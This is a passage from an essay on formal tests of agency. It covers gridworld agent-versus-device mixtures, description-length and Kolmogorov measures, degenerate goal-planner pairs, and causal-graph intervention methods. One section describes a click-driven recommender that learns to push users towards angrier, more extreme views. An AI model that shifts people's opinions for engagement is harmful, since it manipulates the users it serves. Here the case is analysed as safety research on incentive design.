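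This stricter comparison is useful only if the class of devices is fairly small. If the class includes a lookup table for every possible sequence of outputs, one of the tables will fit any record perfectly, and no agent model can do better. So the analyst has to choose between a large class without the guarantee and a small one that might leave out the true mechanism.

### A triangle and four balloons

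Oesterheld's earlier Bayesian scheme has no device models and, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, no specific model of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues supplied both and turned the comparison between agents and devices into a working test.

They use two *mixtures*, one of devices and one of agents. A mixture is an average of many models, weighted by their priors. It never needs more bits than a two-part code that uses its best member, because the average already includes that member's contribution and the others can only add to it. With a mixture, we also don't have to decide how precisely to write down each number in the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* explains that a two-part code requires this decision and that it affects the result.

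Each mixture has a prior probability of 1/2, and the method assumes that nothing else could explain the behaviour. If *M*(device) and *M*(agent) are the probabilities that the mixtures give to the system's outputs, given its inputs, then

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(device) + *M*(agent)).

The general method allows for agents that are uncertain about their environment and learn as they go, but the experiments are simpler. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter can choose the triangle's moves, so there is no hidden fact about whether the triangle is really an agent. The results can only be compared with a person's judgement of each path, and Orseau and colleagues suggest doing this systematically as a further step.

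A device in this world reacts to two things, its last move and the kind of cell now in front of it. There are four possible moves and six kinds of cell (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons), which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device has one fixed move for each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The mixture also includes devices that choose at random, with any four probabilities in each context, and averages over all of these equally. The result is a simple rule for predicting the next move:

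P(move) = (times the device made this move in this context + 1) / (visits to this context + 4).

On the first visit to a context, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The product of these four numbers is 1/35, so four identical moves take 5.1 bits to encode, compared with 8 for guessing. The device mixture therefore adds the bits for its table gradually, and only for the contexts that the triangle enters.

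For the agent mixture, Orseau and colleagues take each balloon in turn as the goal. They give a reward of 1 for reaching it and work out the best move or moves from every position. The supposed agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε is the error rate. Nobody has to choose ε, because the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose that *h* of the triangle's *T* moves were best moves for a given balloon. Averaging over ε gives this particular sequence of hits and misses a probability of

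1 / ((*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *h*)),

where C(*T*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* of the *T* moves are hits. A further factor is needed for each step, because several moves may be equally good or equally bad. Finally, the method averages over the four balloons.

For example, suppose the triangle makes 19 best moves in a row, and two moves were equally good at ten of those steps. The description takes ln 4 nats to name the balloon, ln 20 for the unknown error rate and 10 × ln 2 for the ties. The total is about 11.3 nats, or 16.3 bits, whereas guessing would take 38 bits.

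### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six paths. The likelihood costs below are in nats, and the final column gives the difference in bits.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Better model, and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 28.1 bits |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 9.9 bits |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 16.6 bits |
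| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 36.7 bits |
| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 49.3 bits |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 3.6 bits |

Some of the posterior probabilities in the paper don't follow from these figures. For wall-following, the logarithm of the agent's posterior should be about −25.46, but the paper gives −17.24. The likelihoods are more reliable, and the discrepancies don't change which model is more probable.

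The circling path lasts 25 steps, and encoding it by guessing would take 34.7 nats. The agent mixture needs more than that, while the device mixture needs about half as many nats as guessing. For the straight path, the agent mixture needs fewer nats than the device mixture, but the gap is small because a few simple reactions also produce a fairly straight line.

On the slow route, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would be enough. The agent model still scores better than the device model, and by a wider margin than on the straight path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours. The longer path also provides more evidence. Compared with guessing, which needs 91.5 nats to describe the path, the agent model saves 0.43 bits per step and the device model saves 0.17.

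On the goal-switching path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before arriving. An agent with a fixed goal would have to make many mistakes to move like this, so Orseau and colleagues also let the agent model change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. If the goal never changes, this adds at most ln(*t* + 1) nats to the description length. On this path, it reduces the agent model's description length from 92.14 nats to 30.30. Without it, the device model would be favoured by 40 bits. The same path therefore looks strongly mechanical or strongly purposeful depending on whether the agent model can change goals. The device mixture had no comparable freedom to change its table halfway through.

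The random path shows why a description length must include a penalty for adjustable numbers. Orseau and colleagues list how often the triangle made each move in each context, for 99 of the 100 moves. If we choose the device's probabilities in hindsight to match these counts, describing the 99 moves takes only 118 nats, compared with 137 for guessing, even though the moves were random. In one context, facing a wall after moving up, the triangle happened to go right all four times, so a device fitted in hindsight would go right there every time. The mixture's description length includes the extra length needed to learn such accidents, and its total of 141.64 nats is higher than the total for guessing.

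### What the agent model got for free

The description length used in the experiments counted the agent model's error rate and its choice of one of four goals, which takes 2 bits, but left out its map and planning procedure. If the grid were ten cells by ten, with six possible kinds of cell, writing out a map would take 258 bits, which is more than the agent model's combined margin of 76 bits in the three cases it won.

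Leaving out the map is reasonable if we would have needed it anyway. Qin and Zhang (2026) do something similar in *Agentic System as Compressor* when they measure how many bits a tool or a retrieved document saves an AI system in reconstructing text or chess moves. They don't count the task description, because the sender and the receiver both have it before the message starts. But treating the map as shared knowledge is an assumption that favours the agent model, and it is harder to justify leaving out a planner that nobody would otherwise need.

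The agent model's predictions also depended on the triangle's position, while a device could react only to its last move and the cell ahead. Some of the agent model's lead may come from this extra input and not from assuming a goal. Giving the device mixture a separate context for every position wouldn't help much on a single direct run, because the triangle would enter most cells only once and the mixture would rarely have earlier moves from the same cell to learn from. Over repeated runs to the same balloon, it would gradually learn the route. A fairer experiment would record many runs and give both models the same inputs.

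With only four goals available, some results that favor the device explanation are also less informative than they look. Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that a simple reaction to walls explains its path without assuming any purpose. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so their calculation didn't compare those two explanations and showed only that the triangle wasn't trying to reach a balloon.

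The method compared only two models, so it could not show that both were poor. On the random path it gave the device a probability of 0.92, although guessing would encode the 100 moves in 138.6 nats, fewer than either mixture needs. If we add guessing as a third hypothesis and give all three equal priors, guessing has a probability of about 95 per cent, the device 5 per cent and the agent less than 1 per cent. A high probability for the device may therefore mean only that the agent model was worse.

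Orseau and colleagues also assume that the system is already clearly identified, so they need no bits to specify its boundary. If we had found the triangle by searching through the million subsets of 20 variables, we would have to add 20 bits to the agent model's description length to specify which subset it was. The agent model would then lose its lead on the straight and slow paths, but would still be 29 bits ahead on the goal-switching path.

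*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether agents and non-agents form well-defined classes that such a method could tell apart. The classes were well defined in the gridworld because the experimenters had specified 24 contexts for the devices and four balloons for the agents. If any computer program counts as a device, some devices will contain a goal and a planner.

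## Where does the description-length penalty fail?

Whether an agent model is shorter than a device model can depend on which programs we count as devices. With twenty destinations in the maze, the table of moves takes 4,000 bits, while the agent model takes 740, of which 600 are its map and planner. But a program containing the map, the planner and the list of destinations also turns inputs into outputs. If we count that program as a device, the shortest device description also takes 740 bits, and the agent model is no longer shorter.

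### A planner is also a program

Orseau and colleagues give the general version of this problem. Suppose that the devices include every input-output rule a computer can follow, and that we weight each program by its length as before. This is the *Solomonoff prior*, and it ignores how long a program takes to run. Among the programs is an interpreter, which reads any agent description and works out what that agent would do. So

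device length ≤ agent length + interpreter length.

Suppose that 350 of the maze model's 600 bits describe the planner and the rest describe the map. If we don't count the planner's bits in the agent model, it takes 390 bits for twenty destinations, 350 fewer than the device model. For two hundred destinations, the agent model takes 1,650 bits and the device model takes 2,000, so the difference is still 350. Longer observation doesn't change the difference either, because both models make the same predictions.

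The difference is also limited in the other direction, because we can describe any device as an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device does, using perhaps 30 extra bits. The agent description is therefore at most 30 bits longer than the device description and at most 350 bits shorter. A rock would fall near the first limit and the maze walker near the second, so the comparison still distinguishes them. But how much shorter the agent description is depends on our decision not to count the planner's bits.

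One reply is to penalize computing time too, because a planner may have to search for a long time and a table doesn't. Orseau and colleagues suggest the *speed prior*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's variant of the Solomonoff prior, which makes slow programs less probable. The result depends heavily on the size of the time penalty. Suppose the maze planner takes about a million steps. One common scheme adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, which is only about 20 bits here. Another adds one bit for every step, which would add about a million bits to the planner's length and leave the 4,000-bit table with the smallest total.

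Penalizing only the devices for running time creates a new problem. Orseau and colleagues let the agent model work out the value of each action with no penalty for the computation, and they warn that "everything may look like an agent" as a result. For example, a lamp that flashes the digits of pi might have a 200-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps. Its score as a device is then 240 bits, including 40 for running time. Its score as an agent whose goal is to do whatever this program does is 230 bits, because the time penalty no longer applies. The 10-bit difference favors calling the lamp an agent by odds of about 1,000 to 1.

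The suggested correction counts the length of the goal twice, which raises the lamp's agent description to 460 bits. The factor of two is only an example, and the gridworld experiments didn't test it, because they used four goals with equal weights. Counting the goal twice also makes it harder to recognise an agent with complicated goals. Penalising both models for running time would be more even-handed, but the same program would then get the same penalty under either name, so the two models would tie again.

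### How hard is the goal to achieve?

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy takes a different approach in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. Instead of comparing two descriptions of one policy, she compares the length of a goal with the length of the shortest program that achieves it as well as the system does. Her measure for a policy π is

*g*(π) = sup over *U*, *M* of [ min { *K*(π′) : E_*M*(*U* | π′) ≥ E_*M*(*U* | π) } − *K*(*U*, *M*) ].

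Here *K* is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. *U* is a computable utility function that assigns every infinite history of observations and actions a score between 0 and 1. *M* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The supposed agent's beliefs are the Solomonoff prior with program lengths measured on *M*, and E_*M*(*U* | π) is the expected utility of π under those beliefs.

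To calculate the score, we choose a goal and beliefs, and consider every policy π′ that would do at least as well as π. We take the length of the shortest program for any of these policies, then subtract the bits needed to state the goal and beliefs. "Sup" means that the score is the highest result over all goals and beliefs, or the limit the results approach if none reaches it.

Suppose that a goal and its beliefs take 100 bits to state, and that no program shorter than 5,000 bits does as well as our system. The system then scores at least 4,900. If we instead hide the policy in the utility function, as we did for the rock, the first term is the length of the policy, say 5,000 bits. But the utility function also takes about 5,000 bits because it contains the policy, so the score is roughly zero. Hiding the policy in the beliefs lengthens the description by just as much.

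A rock can't score well either. A system's score can't exceed the description length of its own policy, because that policy always does as well as the system does, and a rock's policy takes only a few bits to describe. For the same reason, a machine with *n* internal states can't score more than roughly *n* log *n* bits. Kosoy leaves open whether any machine comes close to this limit. Random policies are harder to rule out as high scorers, because a random table has a very long description. Kosoy conjectures that choosing policies at random doesn't produce high scores on average, but has no proof.

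A reader raised the more serious objection that a program can pursue a goal very well and still be short. Suppose that a general search procedure takes 400 bits to describe, the goal and beliefs take 100, and an instruction to search for an astronomically long time takes another 20. The resulting policy takes at most 520 bits, so it can't score more than 520, however well it performs.

The same objection applies to the AlphaGo network. A program that tries every continuation of a Go game is short and plays perfectly. It would never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the program counts as a policy that does at least as well as the network. The network's millions of weights therefore add almost nothing to its score for the goal of winning at Go.

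Kosoy agrees that this is an important problem and expects this version of the measure to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would include computing time. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the logarithmic time penalty would add about 565 bits for a program that visited each once. That would at least allow the network to score several hundred bits.

### Five readings of one diner

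To argue that simplicity can't reveal a system's goal, Armstrong and Mindermann compare several explanations of the same behaviour. Each consists of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including any biases. For example, a diner might be trying to save money but order dessert whenever the menu has a picture of it. The first row below is the explanation most of us would give. The next three are what they call degenerate pairs, and the last is the ordinary explanation with both parts reversed.

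| Planner | Goal | The diner, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but swayed by pictures | Save money | Wants to save and gives in to temptation |
| Ignores the goal and follows the policy | None, since everything scores 0 | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he does |
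| Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Always does what he most dislikes |
| The first planner, responding to goals in reverse | Waste money | Wants to waste money and is bad at it |

All five produce the same orders in every restaurant. The degenerate pairs are short. Suppose the shortest pair of any kind that produces the diner's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Running its planner on its goal gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If those steps take 50 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050. The reversed pair is the ordinary one with two minus signs added.

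This doesn't yet show that a length penalty picks the wrong explanation of the diner, because the ordinary explanation might be the shortest pair. The penalty would then favour it by up to 50 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the explanation we would endorse is much longer than the shortest one. They argue for this but present it as a conjecture.

Their main reason is that the ordinary explanation has to specify how far the diner falls short of his goal in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because in two of them the diner never falls short and in the third he falls short by the same amount at every step. Armstrong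 and Mindermann add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract goals from behaviour.

These points show that the ordinary explanation contains a lot of detail, but a detailed explanation can still be the shortest one. The maze walker's goal and planner include where it is heading, which its table of moves leaves out, yet they take 740 bits and the table takes 4,000. Human biases might likewise be part of the shortest program for human behaviour. The reversed pair is a stronger case because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. It is only two minus signs longer than the ordinary explanation, and that difference is very little evidence that somebody wants to save money rather than waste it.

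Penalising computing time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. The planner that ignores its goal runs as fast as the policy. A planner that looks for the highest score would have to run the policy once for each action it considers, unless it can read the goal's source code. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can then recognise a goal of the form "do what this program does" and run the program once. Limiting only the goal's length or only the planner's doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths would exclude those three pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

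Much of this matters less if we only want to detect agents. A player who wants to win and a player who wants to lose but is bad at losing are both agents, so we can classify the player without choosing between the two descriptions. But the pair whose planner does not depend on its goal describes a device, even though it is written as an agent. It is almost as short as the best agent description, so the interpreter problem arises here too.

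Orseau and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance and treating every mistake as random. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about goals or rationality that we can't learn from behaviour alone. They think people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The drawback of treating every mistake as random is that a system with regular biases looks like one that makes many random mistakes, so it may look less like an agent than it is.

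Kosoy's measure also contains an assumption of this kind. If we reverse a competent system's goal, almost any policy does at least as well as the system by the reversed goal, and some of those policies have very short programs. The reversed goal therefore scores badly, but so does the true goal of an incompetent agent. Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that the goals with the highest scores are good candidates for what an agent wants if it is agentic enough. She expects no definite answer for a rock. Another reader pointed out that her first precise statement of this claim was false. We can change the utility of anything that follows an action the agent never takes, and the agent's policy will still be the best one. She accepted the correction and suggested possible repairs.

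We could also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice deciding whether to call or fold in a hand of poker against Bob. One version of her wants the money and calls because her cards are probably better than his. Another wants to flatter Bob by losing and calls because he seems confident. Both versions call, but the first estimates her chances from the cards and the second from Bob's manner. Looking inside Alice's head would reveal her motive only if we could tell what the quantities in her algorithm represent.

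### Changing the language

The length of a description depends on the language we use. Translating a description from one general programming language to another adds at most the length of a translator. That length is fixed for any two languages, but we can choose languages that make it as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in a suitably rigged language, the ordinary account of the diner would be the single symbol "0". They therefore prove their result only for "reasonable" languages, which can build the degenerate and reversed pairs with a few extra bits. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

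More data reduces this dependence, because the bias a language introduces stays fixed while the evidence grows. Suppose the correct model takes 40 bits to describe in one language and 340 in another, while its rival takes 40 in both. An observer who uses the second language starts with a 300-bit bias against the correct model. If the rival needs half a bit more per step than the correct model to encode the data, the evidence offsets this bias after 600 steps.

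But this works only when the models make different predictions. The thermostat's agent model took 36 bits and its device model 21. A heating engineer might use a language with a short word for "hold at this temperature in a house like this one", which would shorten the agent model to 15 bits. The thermostat would then count as an agent by 6 bits instead of a device by 15. Ten years of readings wouldn't change that result, because the two models would encode every reading equally well.

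If every program counts as a device, every agent model has a corresponding device model that makes the same predictions. We can then use more data to learn the system's policy, but not to decide whether to call the system an agent or a device. We can, however, check whether the result stays the same in several plausible description languages. Kosoy's measure changes by at most a fixed amount when we change the reference computer. That amount could determine whether a thermostat counts as an agent, but it would matter much less for a system that scored many thousands of bits.

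### One choice, and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues raise two other objections. The first is that when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its policy is about as short as a description can be. A juror's vote takes one bit to write down. Any account of what the juror wants and believes will take more, even though the juror is clearly an agent.

In this case the method of Orseau and colleagues is inconclusive rather than wrong. Before any votes are observed, the device mixture assigns each possible vote a probability of 1/2, and an agent model can assign at most 1. With equal priors, the probability that the juror is an agent therefore can't rise above 2/3 after one vote. Seeing the same vote repeated in the same case wouldn't help much, because a habit would explain it equally well. We would need to see the juror decide many different cases. With six yes-or-no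 facts to consider, a full table of verdicts takes 64 bits, and a description of what the juror cares about might take fewer. But some systems make only one simple choice, and a length penalty will never identify those as agents.

The other objection concerns a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Kenton and colleagues think a method based on compression may wrongly classify the rock as an agent because it stops the water perfectly. A length penalty handles this simple case, because assigning the rock a goal doesn't shorten the description, just as it didn't for the rock on level ground.

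A close fit is harder to explain by chance when the shape is more complicated. Suppose a pipe has an irregular bend, and the shape of the plug inside it takes 300 bits to describe. Given a description of the pipe, "whatever shape blocks it" might take only 20 bits. Saving 280 bits is very strong evidence that the fit is no coincidence. Perhaps somebody carved the plug, or it was soft wax that set in place. Either way, this is evidence about how the plug got its shape, and it doesn't show that the plug is pursuing anything now. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would fail, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

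### Must an agent be unpredictable?

Some people have the opposite intuition, that a short description counts against agency. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reports a definition that excludes anything whose behaviour a short formula can describe. Under this definition, an agent must keep producing new information, so that the shortest description of its history grows in proportion to time.

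The Go network fails this requirement of unpredictability. If it always plays the move it rates highest, its weights determine its reply to every position. Once we have written down the weights, the only extra bits needed to describe its next million moves are those for its opponents' moves. A perfect Go player would do even worse, because the rules and a search program would describe all of its play. A coin passes easily, since describing *n* flips takes about *n* bits.

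Kapelko recognises the conflict. An ideal optimiser always acts rationally, so it is predictable. Kapelko therefore identifies the agent with its accumulated experience, not just its source code. To predict such an agent, we would need to know its whole past as well as the formula it optimises. This definition fits a person or an animal better than the Go network, whose weights stay fixed while it plays. But it doesn't exclude a machine that stores random numbers and uses them to choose its later actions, because predicting that machine would also require knowing its whole past.

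Agents can seem both simple and complex to describe, and these intuitions are compatible if the first is about the goal and the second about the policy. "Win at Go" is a short goal, but any practical program that plays as well as a Go network may have to be long. A sequence of coin flips takes a long description but serves no short goal, and a rock's behaviour can be described as briefly as any goal we might give it. Kosoy's subtraction gives a high score only when the goal is short and every policy that achieves it equally well is long. For the Go network, this works only if the score also penalises computing time.

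## How can an intervention reveal an agent?

Our two models of the thermostat predict the same outputs under ordinary conditions, so observing it under those conditions can't tell us which model is right. Their predictions differ if somebody replaces the boiler with a cooling unit. If the thermostat follows the rule "on below 20", it will switch the unit on in a cold room and make the room colder. If it aims at 20 degrees and has a chance to learn what the new unit does, it will start switching the unit on when the room is too warm.

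Kenton and colleagues use experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. By this definition, the rock in the pipe is not an agent, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is, because it would charge a different price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. We can apply the definition without knowing in advance which parts of a system make decisions or what they want. It can also cover the juror's single yes-or-no vote, because even a choice that simple can change.

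### Outcomes and mechanisms

To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens, such as whether the boiler is on and how warm the room is. Each object-level variable has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on the others, such as how much the boiler warms the room. A subsystem's policy is the mechanism behind its output. A *mechanised causal graph* is a diagram that contains both kinds of variable, with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another.

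In a purely physical system, we usually expect the mechanisms to be independent. Air gets colder with altitude by the same law however mountainous a country is. Agents break this pattern. For example, a firm's pricing rule depends on how customers respond to prices. An arrow from one mechanism to another, which represents this kind of dependence, is therefore a sign that something may be adapting.

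The two kinds of variable allow two kinds of intervention. An object-level intervention changes one outcome and leaves every mechanism as it was. A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change to how one variable depends on others, so the subsystem can learn about it. Suppose we put a mouse in the same maze repeatedly, and it learns only from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese in every round from now on is a mechanism intervention, and we record the mouse's new policy once it has stopped learning. Moving the cheese in just one round is an object-level intervention, which the mouse can't prepare for. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where some agents know about a change and others don't.

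### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

A mouse that chooses right can arrive there and find the cheese, with probability 0.75 × 0.9, or slip to the left and find it there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1, for a total of 0.70. Choosing left yields 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If we reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two totals swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also change direction if we make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

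| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If *p* and *q* are the probabilities in the first and second columns, going right beats going left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). The formula also shows how an experiment could miss the adaptation. If we reverse the ice and the cheese together, the two changes cancel and the mouse keeps going right. If *p* is 0.5, moving the cheese makes no difference. If we reduce *q* only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45. We therefore have to vary one mechanism at a time, by a large enough amount, and repeat the experiment with the others held at different settings.

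### Finding out what the mouse wants

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects its chances of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two by cutting connections and checking whether the mouse still responds.

One test checks whether the mouse values something for its own sake. Suppose we cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets fed, and the mouse knows this. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means to an end. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be.

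The other test is whether the mouse responds because of what its choice will cause. This time we cut the link between its choice and its position by carrying it to a random side whatever it chooses. A mouse that was choosing in order to get cheese will stop adjusting to the cheese's location, because no choice helps any more. A mouse that turns towards the usual side out of habit will keep doing so, and fails the test.

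An arrow between two mechanisms that passes both tests is a *terminal edge*. This example has only one, from the mechanism for getting cheese to the mouse's policy. It shows that going left or right is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility.

### From experiments to agents

The full procedure has four steps:

1. For every ordered pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and vary the first. If this ever changes the probabilities of the second, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
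2. Apply both cutting tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark those that pass as terminal edges.
3. Label the variable whose mechanism is at the start of a terminal edge as a utility, and the one whose mechanism is at the end as a decision. Treat everything else as chance.
4. Group the decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect. Each group is one agent.

In a chain of ordinary causes, no mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agents. Kenton and colleagues also give a reverse algorithm, which takes a diagram of decisions and utilities and derives which mechanisms should respond to which. An analyst can use it to check a proposed diagram against experiments.

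They prove that the procedure finds the correct agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds in the best possible way to any mechanisms we impose. Agents must also break ties in a fixed order. For example, when *p* is 0.5, both directions are equally good, and a mouse that switched between them for no reason would seem to be responding to something. We must also be able to make any variable follow any deterministic rule. The last two assumptions are that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent, and that only policies have incoming terminal edges.

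The proof uses these assumptions to construct an experiment. Suppose a decision affects a utility through several intermediate variables. We make each variable copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the agent's choice, 0 or 1. The agent chooses 1. When we reverse the last link, the agent chooses 0 instead, which reveals the arrow. If we cut the decision off from everything it affects, all choices become equally good. Because the agent breaks ties in a fixed order, its policy no longer responds to the reversal, so the arrow passes the second test.

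The procedure can go wrong when the assumptions fail. For example, it merges two agents that share a utility, and it can miss someone who makes threats. Suppose a man threatens to break his neighbour's window unless the music stops. Breaking the window would gain him nothing, so his action has no effect on his utility, even though the neighbour's knowledge of his policy may get him some quiet. The procedure would treat his action as chance rather than as a decision. Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions, under which the procedure still finds the decisions but may label other things as decisions.

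Running time is another problem. Twenty variables form 380 ordered pairs, and if each variable has two possible values, the simplest version of the procedure may have to try 2¹⁸, or 262,144, settings of the other eighteen for every pair. In the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' forum post about the paper, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this is right only for the number of pairs. Faster methods exist for systems that satisfy further assumptions.

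### An actor and a critic

In an actor-critic learning program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose one action earns a reward of 2 and another earns 5. The critic learns to predict these values, and the actor chooses the second action because the critic predicts a higher reward for it. If we permanently swap the rewards, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the first action. But if we hold the critic's predictions fixed during the swap, the actor doesn't switch. The critic therefore responds directly to a change in how actions produce rewards, while the actor responds only through the critic.

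The procedure therefore finds two agents: a critic, whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and an actor, whose utility is the rating the critic gives to the chosen action. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself.

An analyst could easily draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanism that follows its advice. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used this drawing in 2019 to question whether such diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives. By the usual criterion for a single agent, the agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. In this drawing, the path from the critic's predictions to their accuracy is direct, so it doesn't include the reward. The analyst would conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the reward, although in practice it is. Experiments would prevent this mistake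 by showing that the actor adapts too. They wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the usual criterion doesn't apply to two agents, and Kenton and colleagues leave open what should replace it.

A different diagram, with only one agent, gives the right answer. If we leave out the critic and treat the whole program as a single decision-maker, its action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The state and the reward now both lie on the path to the utility. Kenton and colleagues called this description accurate but less detailed, without explaining why it was accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that it is, by matching mechanism interventions in the detailed model with interventions in the simpler one and showing that both models then give the same probabilities for the variables they share. In the simpler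 model, the program's policy is always the best one for obtaining reward, and the critic's learning is part of how that policy adapts.

### A recommender that looks safe

A system that recommends content to get clicks might push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. As a safeguard, Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the ordinary diagram of this design, a recommendation can still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so the recommender seems to have no reason to change anyone's mind.

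Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose engineers train the click predictor on old records, and that people who saw angry posts became angrier and clicked more. The predictor learns that angry posts get clicks, so the recommender shows more of them. If people had become bored instead, the records would have been different, and so would the predictor and the recommendations. The recommender's policy therefore responds to how its content changes people. The policy would not respond to this if the engineers had used a formula that didn't depend on such records. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, and only the mechanised graph distinguishes them. They conclude that we can trust an analysis of incentives based on the ordinary diagram only if no mechanisms other than policies respond to anything.

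They interpret the recommender's response as goal-directed influence on its users. The evidence for this is weaker than for the mouse, because the only terminal edge into the policy comes from the predicted clicks. The experiments would show that the recommender's policy depends on how people's opinions change, but not that changing opinions is one of its goals.

### Thermostats and frozen networks

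An ordinary thermostat would not adapt to the cooling unit, so it is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have designed it to switch the unit on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by trial and error in the same way. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network's policy can't adapt, so the finished network generally isn't an agent. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent.

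This conflicts with the length penalty's result for the Go network, which strongly favours describing the network by its goal. If we changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep surrounding territory and losing. "It wants to win at Go" is still an excellent short description of how the network plays the ordinary game, but it poorly predicts what the network would do if winning required something else.

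Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This may be so, but counting that process as part of the agent makes agents very common. A carpenter who cuts a wedge to fit a door would have cut a different wedge for a different door, so the wedge and the carpenter together pass the test as easily as the thermostat and its designers. It seems more natural to call the carpenter the agent and the wedge a piece of wood. In the longer discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical system and would find it strange to include the process that made it.

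It helps to say how quickly a system adapts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the speed of adaptation with mechanism interventions on different timescales, as part of treating agency as a matter of degree. We could then say that thermostats adapt when engineers redesign them and people adapt within minutes.

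Language models are harder to classify, because whether they can adapt depends on what we call their policy. MacDermott and colleagues class them with systems that learn from others, partly because a user can teach them things in a prompt without changing their weights. If a policy is a rule that covers every possible history of inputs, a network with fixed weights never changes its policy. But if the policy is the rule the network follows after reading a particular prompt, a new prompt can change it.

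### What counts as a mechanism?

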